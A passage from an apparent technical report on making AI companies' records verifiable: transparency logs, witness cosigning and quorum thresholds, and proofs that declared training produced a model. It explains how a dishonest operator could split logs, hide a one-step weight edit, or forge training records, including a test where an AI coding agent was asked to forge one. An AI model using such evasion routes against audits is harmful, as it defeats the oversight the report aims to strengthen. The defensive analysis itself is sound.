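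An outsider who holds a tree head can detect the deletion of entries it covers, but not of later ones. Suppose the company deletes entries 6 and 7 to hide the rollback in April. If the auditor holds the tree head for all seven entries, the company cannot produce a log without those two that matches it. If her latest tree head is from March, the five remaining entries pass her check. A company that publishes a tree head once a month can therefore delete up to a month of entries unnoticed.

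Ma and Tsudik propose a different defence, in which the machine combines the signatures on all entries into one running signature, then replaces its signing key after each entry and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in later lacks the old keys and can't remove earlier entries from the running signature. This helps a company protect its log from hackers, but it does much less for the hospital, because a dishonest company could keep a copy of the first key and sign a whole new log.

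### When an entry is safely stored

Entries can also disappear in a crash. A computer normally holds new data briefly in temporary memory before writing it to disk, and a power cut during that time destroys the data. A program that answers before it stores the record can therefore lose the record of an answer it has already given. Outsiders would have trouble telling such an accident from deliberate truncation.

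Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype to measure the overhead of closing this gap. The program checks each request to an AI system against a fixed rule, logs the decision, and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record had reached the disk. In *buffered* mode, the program returns the receipt without waiting for the disk. In the two synchronised modes, it waits until the computer reports that the write is complete. A separate program periodically gathers the records into a Merkle tree with a signed statement that contains the hash of the previous tree's statement.

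Beshane ran the test on an Apple M4 Pro computer. With four requests in progress at a time and prompts of 2,048 bytes, the medians over 20 repetitions were as follows:

| Mode | Time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only, no record | 0.0009 milliseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Data synchronisation | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Full synchronisation | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

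Waiting for the disk made each request about 113 times slower than in buffered mode. The cryptography took little time by comparison. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took 4 millionths of a second. Handling more requests at once didn't speed up the synchronised modes, which stayed near 243 requests per second, because the program writes entries one at a time to keep them in order.

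A delay of 16 milliseconds is irrelevant for a log of updates to a model, and it would hardly matter for a chatbot's answers, which often take seconds to write. The limit of 240 records per second matters more. One log can take about 21 million records a day, so a very large service would have to run many logs or write records to disk in batches.

These figures come from one computer and one simple text-matching rule, with no network, so they are a rough guide at best. But they do come from the code the paper describes. Beshane wrote this version because the released prototype of an earlier version had failed to reproduce that version's published performance claims.

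The receipts also help against omission. A hospital that keeps one can demand the matching record, and if the receipt shows that the record reached the disk, the company can't easily blame a power cut for its loss. Beshane acknowledges that, without a receipt, the design doesn't prevent the company from discarding a record before it goes into a tree. The design also doesn't stop someone from replacing the whole log with an older copy.

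### A log that was false from the start

A sceptical regulator might say that hashing a company's own log proves very little, because the company can write a false log from the start, with an entry for a retraining that never happened.

Haber and Stornetta imagine a company that handles many documents every day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company routinely timestamps everything, then by the time it learns which documents it would like to change, it can no longer change them unnoticed. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". To save money, the company can timestamp only a list of the day's document hashes.

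This would have worked for the May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt. Before 14 May, xAI had no particular reason to falsify its record of that night's prompt. If its servers had automatically logged a hash of the full prompt every time it changed, a regulator could have demanded the text of the edit and checked it against the log. It would also work for the thousands of routine entries that a training run produces, such as restarts and discarded model checkpoints, because a company can't know which of them an inspector will ask about.

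The reply is much weaker when the company knows what people will ask. On 1 March the company in the example knows that the hospital will want to hear about the retraining. Volkswagen knew that regulators would test its cars' emissions, and programmed the cars in advance to pass. Early commitment still forces a company that lies to invent the supporting details at once and stick to them, though it can't make the company honest. If the false entry claims six days of retraining on 500 chips, the log for those days should show the chips running, and the electricity bill, which another company issued, should show the power they used. Haber and Stornetta illustrate their argument with examples and don't measure how much harder lying becomes. That probably depends on how many of these details come from people the company doesn't control.

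A company could also hedge by logging one entry that says "retrained" and another that says "filter added", then revealing whichever suits it later, because commitments hide their contents. The tree head gives some protection because it includes the number of entries, so an auditor can insist on seeing all of them. But the company could still present a split view by keeping two logs and showing them to different people. Each log would pass every check in this section, so outsiders would discover the trick only by comparing the tree heads they had received.

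## What a witness's signature does and does not say

Suppose the hospital wants to hear that the company retrained its assistant, but a regulator would demand a costly new assessment after any retraining. The company keeps a separate log for each. Entry 4 describes a retraining in the hospital's log and a new filter in the regulator's. The logs have the same number of entries but different roots, and the hospital and the regulator have no particular reason to compare the roots.

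Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, write that every existing design deals with such a split view by relying on something outside the log, such as a public bulletin board, a blockchain, or *gossip*, in which participants use a separate channel to compare what they received. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that the Certificate Transparency specification called for gossip but left the mechanism to future work. Gossip fails for anyone who can't reach the other participants. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that an attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block the comparison permanently.

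Kucherenko and colleagues propose that users of a messaging service sign the tree heads they receive and pass them to their contacts through the service itself. A user who loses her phone would meet one contact in person to set up new keys. The method assumes that all users are online in every round, and the researchers concede that it isn't ready for use. It would also work poorly for an AI company's customers, since most of them don't know each other. It is more practical to have witnesses compare the tree heads before anyone relies on them.

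### Witnesses, monitors, auditors and notaries

For a log, the witness's job is narrow. A witness remembers the latest tree head it signed, and it signs a new one only if a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Three other outsiders do work that is easy to confuse with this:

| Role | What it examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Successive tree heads | Changes to a log it has signed before | False entries |
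| Monitor | The entries | Wrong or unexpected entries | Entries that the company shows only to others |
| Auditor | Whatever rules it agreed to check | Breaches of those rules | Anything outside its task |
| Notary | One document and the clock | Backdating | Changes to the rest of the log |

A witness doesn't read the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness to that log could not tell whether an entry describes legitimate firmware. An AI company may welcome this, because it can have its log witnessed without revealing the entries. According to Mih's *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (2026), a draft standard for private logs, the tree heads reveal only the number of entries and how often the company publishes. But the hospital can't ask a witness what entry 4 contains, because the witness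 never received it.

The word "auditor" has no single meaning. IETF's *RFC 9162*, the newer specification for Certificate Transparency, uses "audit" for checks on the logs themselves, while transparency.dev groups auditors with monitors, who check the entries. Cloudflare calls itself an auditor when it verifies the proofs that WhatsApp publishes about its directory of users' encryption keys. The auditor in the earlier examples, who kept the March tree head and compared it with the April one, was acting as a witness.

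A notary does the same job as the timestamping services described earlier. If the company takes both of its logs to a notary on 1 March, the notary can truthfully stamp both tree heads. Mih's draft therefore distinguishes services that only register or timestamp a tree head from those that first compare it with the last one they accepted. The draft also describes a witness run by the log's own producer as only "a replica".

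### Witness cosigning

Syta and colleagues designed their system, CoSi, for any *authority* that signs statements many people rely on, such as a certificate authority or a company that sends out software updates. Before the authority publishes a statement, it sends it to a group of witnesses, who add their own signatures, or *cosignatures*. Users' software rejects a statement that has too few cosignatures. The check needs no internet connection, so an attacker can't prevent it by blocking the user's connection.

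The cosignatures mean that the witnesses have seen the statement and "not immediately found" it to be wrong. Witnesses can check that the date is roughly right, that the log's entries are in sequence, and that only one file exists for a given version number. They can sometimes do more, such as rebuilding a program from its source code, but that can take hours. For slow checks, Syta and colleagues suggest two cosignatures, one for "seen" and one for "validated". The witnesses to the company's log could sign on 1 March that they had seen the entry for version 2, and withhold the "validated" signature until somebody had checked the retraining.

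Even a witness that checks nothing makes secret fraud harder. Someone who steals an update service's signing key could otherwise send a doctored update to one person without anybody else knowing. With cosigning, the thief has to show the doctored update to honest witnesses or steal their keys too.

A large group of witnesses creates a practical problem. Eight thousand separate signatures of 64 bytes each would add half a megabyte to every statement. CoSi combines them into one signature, using a public value G for which anyone can compute G^x from x but nobody can in practice work back from G^x to x. Witness i has a secret key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. To sign a statement S:

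1. Each witness picks a random secret number vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = G^vᵢ.
2. The authority multiplies all the Vᵢ together to get V and computes the hash c = H(V ‖ S).
3. Each witness returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ.
4. The authority adds up all the rᵢ to get r. The joint signature is the pair (c, r).

To check the signature, a user multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get X, then computes G^r · X^c. The secret keys cancel out, because

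(Σvᵢ − c·Σxᵢ) + c·Σxᵢ = Σvᵢ

so the result is V. The user hashes V with the statement and compares the result with c. If anyone has changed the statement, or if a witness on the list didn't take part, the two don't match.

The witnesses form a tree, so the authority doesn't have to contact thousands of them itself. Each witness combines its own numbers with those from the witnesses below it and passes the result up. In tests with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, and the largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Collecting the signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

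The joint signature takes less than 100 bytes if nearly all the witnesses sign. When some are offline, it includes a list of who took part, which for 8,000 witnesses adds at most about a kilobyte. Users can then decide whether enough witnesses signed.

CoSi can't let anyone become a witness, because an attacker could sign up thousands of fake ones. Somebody has to choose the witnesses, and everyone who checks a signature has to know the list.

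### The current protocol

Logs today have far fewer witnesses, and they attach each witness's signature separately. Their common rules are in the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from C2SP, a community project for cryptographic standards. Suppose the company's log has grown from four entries in March to seven in April, and a witness signed the March tree head. The protocol then works as follows:

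1. The company's server sends the witness the old size (4), a consistency proof (the single hash l), and the new tree head, which the company has signed.
2. The witness checks that it knows this log and that the company's signature is valid.
3. It looks up the last tree head it signed for this log. If that tree head doesn't cover exactly four entries, the witness refuses and returns the size it has on record.
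4. It checks the consistency proof against the March root, k, and the April root.
5. It saves the April tree head.
6. It signs the April tree head, with the current time, and returns the signature.

In step 4 the witness takes k from its own memory. The company sends only the old size, so it cannot supply a false root. If the witness has signed the hospital's four-entry log and the company now submits the regulator's, the sizes match but the roots don't, so the witness refuses to sign. It may keep the rejected request, which can serve as evidence because it carries the company's signature.

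The witness has to check its memory and save the new tree head as one uninterrupted operation. Suppose it does these separately, and two requests arrive together, one for a log of five entries and one for seven. The witness checks both against the March tree head, saves and signs the seven-entry version, then saves and signs the five-entry one. Its saved tree head now covers only the first five entries, so the company could replace entries 6 and 7, and the witness would sign the altered log too.

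None of this takes much computing. A witness stores only one tree head per log. IPng Networks, a company that runs two witnesses, has tested one with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second. An AI company that changes its assistant twice a week would add very little to the load.

As of April 2026, the specification leaves open how monitors should get their tree heads. Suppose the hospital receives the April tree head with the required signatures, while the company keeps giving a monitor the one from March. The monitor sees a genuine log with genuine signatures but never learns of the rollback on 6 April. A section marked as unfinished states that it must not be possible to separate users from monitors in this way, or by splitting the log. Monitors may need to collect more signatures than users do. Some logs could gather the extra signatures, but others might not be able to, so witnesses would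 have to deal with monitors directly. C2SP's contributors were still discussing a mechanism.

### What one signature means

The hospital will usually see one tree head with a few signatures, and none of the earlier tree heads. In November 2022, two developers of Sigsum, a free-software project for transparency logs, disagreed on its mailing list about what a witness's signature means in isolation. Niels Möller raised the question, and Dahlberg (2022) answered that the signature means the log has only ever grown, as far as the witness has seen. Dahlberg granted that this is trivial for the first tree head a witness signs, since the witness has nothing to compare it with, and added that the signature rules out only split views the witness has come across.

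Möller (2022) replied that two signatures by one witness do amount to a claim about the log, namely that the larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one. In Möller's view, a single signature doesn't, because the recipient has to assume that it may be the witness's first. It is instead a claim about the witness's memory, that the witness has recorded this tree and will notice if the company later removes something. Dahlberg agreed that this is the central part but held that a single signature is also a claim about the log.

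After Sigsum had added times to its signatures, Möller restated them as three claims by the witness:

1. It has seen this tree, which this log published.
2. At the stated time, this was the newest tree it had seen from the log.
3. The tree includes every entry in this log that the witness has ever signed for.

On this account, consistency proofs are just an efficient way for the witness to make sure that the third claim is true. None of the claims is that the log is append-only.

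The disagreement matters when a witness signs a log for the first time. Suppose the company alters entry 2 in mid-March and asks a witness to sign for the first time on 1 April. Under the C2SP protocol, the company submits an old size of zero and an empty proof, and the witness signs. Dahlberg's claim and Möller's third claim are both true, but only because the witness has seen no other version. The hospital cannot tell from the signature that the witness had no earlier record of the log.

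Möller is therefore right about what a stranger can infer from one signature. Dahlberg's reading suits someone who knows that the witness has followed the log since January. The hospital could learn this by asking for an earlier tree head signed by the same witness, which would give it Möller's pair of signed tree heads.

1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), an anonymous draft on logs for AI agents, makes this a rule: software must not report a log as "witnessed" based on a first signature. According to the draft, renaming the log or deleting the witness's stored data can make a witness start afresh. The draft is not authoritative, and nobody outside the project had yet rebuilt its verification software, but the project added the rule after independent reviewers found this defect in its own program.

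Honest witnesses can also leave a split view undetected if different people rely on different witnesses. Suppose the hospital trusts witnesses A, B and C, and a monitor trusts D, E and F. The company submits one log to the first three and a different log to the rest. All six sign honestly, so the hospital and the monitor each see three valid signatures, and neither learns that the other has a different log.

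Möller called this case "somewhat pathologic" and concluded that users and monitors need to share witnesses. He also suggested that a witness should stay anonymous until the log has committed to a tree head, so that the log's operator can't choose a version to suit the witness. But in the C2SP protocol, the company's server contacts the witness, so the company knows which witness it is dealing with before it sends anything.

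### How many signatures to require

The hospital and the monitor can agree on a list of witnesses and how many must sign, but they also have to allow for dishonest witnesses. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about individual AI decisions, warns that a compromised witness can sign conflicting tree heads, so the format's "witnessed" label doesn't rule out a split view.

Suppose there are n witnesses, of whom b are dishonest, and everyone requires q signatures. To get two conflicting logs accepted, the company needs q signatures on each, or 2q in all. Each of the n − b honest witnesses will sign only one of the two logs, but each dishonest witness may sign both. The company can therefore collect at most

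(n − b) + 2b = n + b

signatures. If 2q is greater than n + b, it can't get enough. The hospital and the monitor are safe if

q > (n + b) / 2

With ten witnesses, three of them dishonest, the right-hand side is 6.5, so a log needs seven signatures. If six were enough, the company could give one log to three of the honest witnesses and a different log to the other four. The three dishonest witnesses could sign both, giving the logs six and seven signatures.

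Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, so q can't be more than n − b, the number of honest witnesses. Here the seven honest witnesses are just enough to keep the log going. Combining the two conditions gives n > 3b, so fewer than a third of the witnesses may be dishonest. Syta and colleagues give the same rule as 2f + 1 signatures out of 3f + 1 witnesses, of whom f may be faulty. *QUASI* (2026), a design for joint attestations that future quantum computers should not be able to forge, uses the same numbers.

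The next table applies the formula to several rules:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |

One dishonest witness is enough to defeat a simple majority rule such as two of three or three of five. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) uses both as examples, and one of Sigsum's test configurations requires two of three for reliability. Two of three is reasonable for testing, but it isn't enough for a hospital that suspects the company of bribing a witness.

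If the hospital just wants to know that at least one honest witness has seen the tree head, it needs only b + 1 signatures, or four out of ten in the example. Those four signatures would not stop the company from showing the monitor a different log.

Monitors can compensate for users who accept few signatures, which may be why the C2SP specification suggests that monitors collect more. Suppose there are n witnesses, b of them dishonest. If users require q signatures and monitors require m, at least one honest witness has signed for both as long as q + m is greater than n + b. With ten witnesses, three of them dishonest, monitors must require at least nine signatures if users accept five. But if two witnesses are offline or uncooperative, the monitors can't get nine.

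### Witnesses that fail together

In this calculation, a witness counts as dishonest if it signs two conflicting logs for any reason, including a software fault or a court order. This makes b hard to estimate, especially when one cause can affect several witnesses at once.

Common ownership is the easiest case to spot. Sigsum's first built-in configuration for real use relies on three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that their shared parent company is a weakness. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad also run the two logs that the configuration accepts, so the parent company has ties to every log and witness in it. If the parent company ordered them all to cooperate in a split view, b would go from zero to three, and even a rule requiring all three witnesses to sign would fail. Nobody has suggested that it has done so, and Rudberg expects later configurations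 to add more independent witnesses.

The ArmoredWitness network has 15 devices held by custodians around the world. Google's TrustFabric team, which builds logs and witnesses, operates them all, so transparency.dev counts the network as a single "reputational unit". The devices' hardware and software are open to inspection, and a public log records their firmware updates, so outsiders have a good chance of finding a malicious update. Spreading the devices among custodians also makes it harder for anyone to seize them all at once. A hospital worried about TrustFabric itself should still count the 15 signatures as one.

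Shared software can make honest witnesses fail together. In notes for one release, Sigsum told all users of its installation scripts to upgrade a shared package of witness tools because earlier versions had bugs, though nothing in the notes suggests that the bugs led to false signatures. 1F916 Protocol Project's draft describes a fault that could have led to them. The project's verification code halved numbers in a way that, in some programming languages, gives wrong results above about 4.3 billion. For a log larger than that, a cheat could forge a consistency proof with almost no effort. Ten independent organisations running that code as witnesses would all accept the same forged proof.

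A government can put pressure on several witnesses too. Syta and colleagues noted that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency by secretly obtaining the keys of one certificate authority and two logs, or by coercing them into signing. Suppose four of the ten witnesses are in one country, and a secret court order there forces them to sign whatever the company submits. If the other six split evenly between two versions of the log, each version gets seven signatures. Requiring eight would prevent this, but the same four witnesses could stop the log by refusing to sign.

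A better response is to count groups of witnesses. The hospital could treat the four as one unit, which signs only when three of them do, leaving seven independent units instead of ten. Requiring signatures from five of the seven would withstand two dishonest units, and a court order in that country would account for only one of them. CoSi allows rules of this kind, but they depend on how well the hospital knows who owns, pays and can compel each witness, which cryptography can't show.

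### Witness networks today and AI

Most of the witnesses that follow the C2SP protocol are still test services. Google lists one witness for development and one for *staging*, the last stage of testing before real use, and says it is still preparing one for production. IPng Networks runs a testing and a staging witness, and its production witness has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one that runs the latest development version of its software and is fairly likely to have bugs. The exceptions are Sigsum's three production witnesses, which people who download the file-encryption program age can already use to check its releases.

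These networks cover AI models only indirectly. OmniWitness, a program that many witnesses run, can follow Sigstore's log, which includes signatures on AI models. If a publisher quietly removed a model's signature from the log, a witness could therefore discover it. But the witness handles this log like any other, without identifying which entries concern AI. *The Architecture of Accountability* (Blauzvern, 2026), a talk by one of Sigstore's maintainers, still listed transparency for AI models and agents under "Future Domains".

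The closest case in a large AI service is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises messages and suggests replies on Meta's servers. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that Meta submits the hash of each new program, model and system prompt to a log run by Cloudflare. Cloudflare adds the time and returns a signature. The servers load a model or prompt only with proof that it is in the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), an outside security review, also says that Cloudflare keeps these logs.

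This gives outsiders more than most AI companies offer, since Meta can't rewrite the log by itself. However, Meta says the log is simple and has no Merkle tree, so outsiders can't check it with the short consistency proofs that witnesses use. The paper also describes no group of witnesses who compare tree heads. In the calculation above, there is therefore one outside party, and b has to be zero. Researchers can inspect the logged programs, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. For those, Cloudflare's signature shows that Meta registered a certain hash at a certain time, much as a notary's would.

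Apple publishes the software that runs on its AI servers. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* adds an append-only record of the hardware it uses in Google's data centres, but doesn't mention outside witnesses. Some newer projects do use them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, the research system that records what AI agents do, adopts Syta and colleagues' cosigning for its logs. The 1F916 project reports taking witnessed tree heads every five minutes for a community of more than 600 agents.

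An AI company could ask for witnesses now. The C2SP protocol suits large numbers of logs that rarely change, and Google tells log operators how to apply. For now, most signatures would come from services whose operators promise only their best efforts. The hospital would still have to choose which witnesses to trust and how many to require.

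## Proving that the declared training produced the new model

Enough honest witnesses can stop the company from keeping two logs, but a single log can still contain a false entry. Entry 4, which describes a retraining that turned version 1 into version 2, may be false. To confirm it, somebody has to check the calculation itself.

### One step of training

The company starts from the weights of version 1 and changes them in many small steps. In each step it gives the model a *batch* of examples, such as questions about medicines with safe answers, and measures the error in the model's answers. It then computes each weight's *gradient*, which is how fast the error grows as that weight increases, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the company has chosen a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 =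 0.48.

Most training also uses an *optimizer*, a rule that takes earlier gradients into account and so has to remember running averages of them. If W stands for the weights, s for this memory (the *optimizer state*) and d for the batch, a step is a function f:

(Wᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(Wᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

The function contains everything else the company declared, such as the learning rate and the way of measuring error. A retraining of 1,000 steps is a chain from W₀, the weights of version 1, to W₁₀₀₀, the weights of version 2. The manifests already contain the hashes of W₀ and W₁₀₀₀, so the auditor lacks evidence only about the steps between them.

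An outsider could repeat every training step, but that takes as much computation as the original training. It also works only if the same inputs always give the same outputs, so engineers have to prevent small rounding differences by fixing the order in which the chips add numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, repeated 2,100 steps this way on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. They had to save the position in the data and in the random-number sequence, as well as the weights and the optimizer's averages, because all of these affect the next step.

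To avoid repeating the whole training run, either the auditor can replay a random sample of the steps, or the company can supply a mathematical proof that it carried them out.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first well-known replay scheme. During training, the company saves model checkpoints and a list of the batches it used. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

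The scheme was meant partly for disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but no record of the training steps that led to them, and Jia and colleagues argued that inventing those steps by working backwards takes at least as much computation as training. Because different hardware gives slightly different results, their verifier accepts small discrepancies. Other researchers later found ways to make false proofs with little computation, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

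With exact replay, the verifier no longer has to tolerate discrepancies. It still needs the checkpoints, though, and storing thousands of copies of a large model is expensive.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of the saved copies with short fingerprints. The "witness" in their title is the finished record of the training, so it isn't a witness in the sense used so far. No independent party observes the training. Instead, a small program called the attester runs beside it on the company's own machines and does the following at each step:

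1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state, and hashes of the batch.
2. After the company has run the step, it records the same fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It computes a random-looking number from the record so far, using a secret that the company doesn't have. With a setting of 1%, about one number in a hundred triggers a check.
4. If there is a check, it restores the old weights and optimizer state, runs the declared step again and compares the results.
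5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then replaces its signing key.

The company must commit to the result of each step before it can know whether the attester will check that step. It also can't keep restarting the training until the checks happen to miss the false steps, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned one as a failure.

An ordinary hash of the weights would work as a fingerprint, but hashing billions of numbers at every step is slow. Liu and Sharma use a *sketch*, which multiplies the weights by fixed random numbers, adds up the results and hashes only the totals. Take a row of three weights, 2, 5 and 1, and the multipliers 3, 1 and 2. The total is

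2×3 + 5×1 + 1×2 = 13

Changing one weight always changes the total, but changing two may not. If the company raises the first weight to 3 and lowers the second to 2, the total is still 13. With several sets of multipliers, the company has to keep every total the same to hide a change. Liu and Sharma prove that if there are l sets, a hidden change almost certainly has to alter at least l + 1 weights in the row.

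One hash covers the whole batch and fixes its content. Others cover every short stretch of text in it, so a verifier can later search the record for a particular passage. For example, if the hospital has its own test questions about medicines, an auditor could check that the company didn't train version 2 on them. The attester also measures the size of the program that carries out the step, because a company could otherwise hide undeclared training data inside the program.

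Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. With checks on 1% of steps, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A ten-day training run would therefore take less than twelve days. A company that wants outsiders to believe its account of the retraining could tolerate that delay, although the extra time and memory might differ for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

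### How many false steps a sample catches

Suppose k steps are false and the attester checks each step with probability p. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so they all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| False steps | Caught with 1% checks | Caught with 10% checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
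| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of steps, so a hundred false steps are as likely to be caught in a run of a million steps as in a run of a thousand. However, the attester has to replay a thousand times as many steps in the longer run.

Suppose the company in the example never retrained version 1 and invented a record of 1,000 steps to connect it to a barely altered copy. Nearly all the steps would be false, so checking 1% of the steps would catch the fraud with a probability of more than 99.99%. This is an improvement on a log entry that only says "retrained".

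A company that did retrain the model but cheated in a few steps is much harder to catch. Xia and colleagues point out that a false step doesn't make the later ones false. The later steps start from the altered weights, but the company can compute them correctly, and they pass if the auditor replays only those steps.

### An edit made in one step

Suppose the company carries out 999 of the 1,000 steps honestly, but in the remaining one it also makes an undeclared change, such as adding a habit of recommending one manufacturer's medicines. An attester who replays 1% of the steps has a 1% chance of catching this. To have a 99% chance, the attester would have to replay 99% of them.

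The change doesn't have to be small. The company could train a different model in secret and swap its weights in.

The sketches are meant to limit such swaps. If the company changes the weights between steps 500 and 501, the sketch at the end of one record doesn't match the sketch at the start of the next. If it changes them after the last step, the released weights don't match the final sketch. The verifier compares all of these sketches rather than a sample, so the company can't rely on a mismatch going unchecked.

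In a swap inside a step, the company runs something other than the declared function, and the attester records a sketch of whatever weights come out. The next step starts from those weights, so the chain looks continuous, and only a replay of that step can expose the swap.

Even a replay may miss a false step. The attester compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If the company has altered only weights and kept the sketch unchanged, only the comparison of that one weight can expose the change. The sketch forces a hidden change to touch more weights, but these could still be a small share of a large model. The formula above assumes that a replay always exposes a false step, so it gives the best case for the auditor.

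Liu and Sharma's experiments are more encouraging than this worst case. They tried to make a 100-million-weight model behave differently on chosen texts without changing the sketch, and the sketch detected every altered model they report. They also slipped undeclared text into the training data, and the system caught nearly every attempt large enough to do harm. But they spread that text evenly over the run, which creates many false steps, while putting it all into one batch would create only one.

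### Trusting the attester

If the company could copy the attester's keys or alter its code, it could produce a perfect record of a training run that never took place. Liu and Sharma's mathematical argument assumes a cryptographically secure link between the attester and the rest of the system. To save time, their implementation uses *white-box cryptography*, which hides keys inside scrambled code on a machine the attacker controls. They call it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify this code.

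Liu and Sharma tested the assumption by giving the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asking it to make a false record that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit, and call part of the protection "best-effort".

This is weak evidence for the hospital's purposes. Liu and Sharma built the system for a public leaderboard of research models, where cheating brings a better ranking. A company that wants to avoid an expensive regulatory assessment has more to gain from cheating, and it can have a team of engineers work on it for months with complete control of the machines.

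Alternatively, an outsider can do the replaying, as in ReplayAudit. The company commits to a record of every step, saves the complete training state at intervals, and seals everything under one Merkle root at the end. A public source of random numbers selects the steps to check only after everything is sealed. To check a step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier saved state and runs the training forward to that step on her own machine. The prototype used a simpler source of randomness, but it rejected a 7-billion-weight training run that contained a false report.

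The auditor no longer has to trust a program on the company's machines, but the company has to let her see the weights and the training data. It might agree to show them to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but it would hardly show them to a rival state.

Xia and colleagues also tried to improve on purely random sampling by having the auditor replay steps with unusual reported figures more often. For example, swapping in another model in one step produces an unusually large update. This helps against some kinds of cheating. In 200-step runs, the steps given high priority for replay included 9 of 15 with a falsified learning rate but only 1 of 15 that were skipped. For the same chance of selecting a false step, auditing took 49% and 67% less time than with random sampling in two tests with falsified learning rates, but 38% more in one test with skipped steps.

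A company could disguise a large swap by spreading it over several hundred training steps, but if 459 steps were false, randomly checking 1% of all steps would catch at least one of them 99% of the time. A small, harmful edit made in a single step could escape both kinds of sampling.

### Proving a step without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Here the hidden data, called the secret input, are the weights and the batch. The statement is that the declared function f uses a committed batch to turn one set of committed weights into another.

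According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a company that swaps in other examples, skips or reorders updates, or changes the declared settings has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. If the company proves every step, no sampling is needed, so an edit made in a single step would no longer go undetected. But the proof doesn't show that the training data were good. If the declared examples contain dangerous advice, the company can still produce a valid proof that it trained on them.

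Most systems for large models combine three techniques. The first is a commitment that the company can open in part. The company commits to a whole table of numbers, such as a weight matrix, and cannot change it afterward. It can later prove what a particular value in the table is, or the result of a formula built from the table.

The second technique, *sumcheck*, deals with the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and the auditor wants to confirm the sum without adding up the terms herself. Suppose the terms are 0, 3, 2 and 6, and the company claims that they add up to 11. The formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy gives these four terms when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then takes three steps:

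1. The company adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the resulting formula, p(x) = 5x + 3. The auditor checks that p(0) + p(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 4, and computes p(4) = 23. The company sends the formula for g(4, y), which is q(y) = 7y + 8. The auditor checks that q(0) + q(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The auditor picks another random number, say 5, and computes q(5) = 43. The company uses its commitment to prove that g(4, 5) is also 43.

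If the company claimed a sum of 12, it would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 6x + 3. This agrees with the true formula only at x = 0. Unless the auditor happens to pick 0, the company has to defend another false number in step 2 and contradict its own commitment in step 3. In real systems, the auditor picks from such a huge range of numbers that hitting one where the formulas agree is practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion terms. Zero-knowledge versions mask the numbers the company sends.

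The third technique, *lookup*, handles functions that are awkward to express with addition and multiplication, such as the exponentials in a language model. The system puts every valid input-output pair into a table. The company proves that each pair it used is in the table, without revealing which ones. For 16-bit numbers, the table has 65,536 entries.

### What the proofs cost

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues proved that they had trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 4 gigabytes of data. The training took about one second and the proof about 70 minutes.

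Systems now exist for language models, mostly for *low-rank fine-tuning*. In this method the company freezes the model's weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that it adds to them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs that developers had reported and measured several systems themselves. The developers of VeriLoRA had reported two to four minutes for one step on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues' own measurements of VeriLoRA were less favourable:

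| Model and length of input | Proving one step | Checking the proof | Proving compared with the plain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 12 seconds | 5,000 times |
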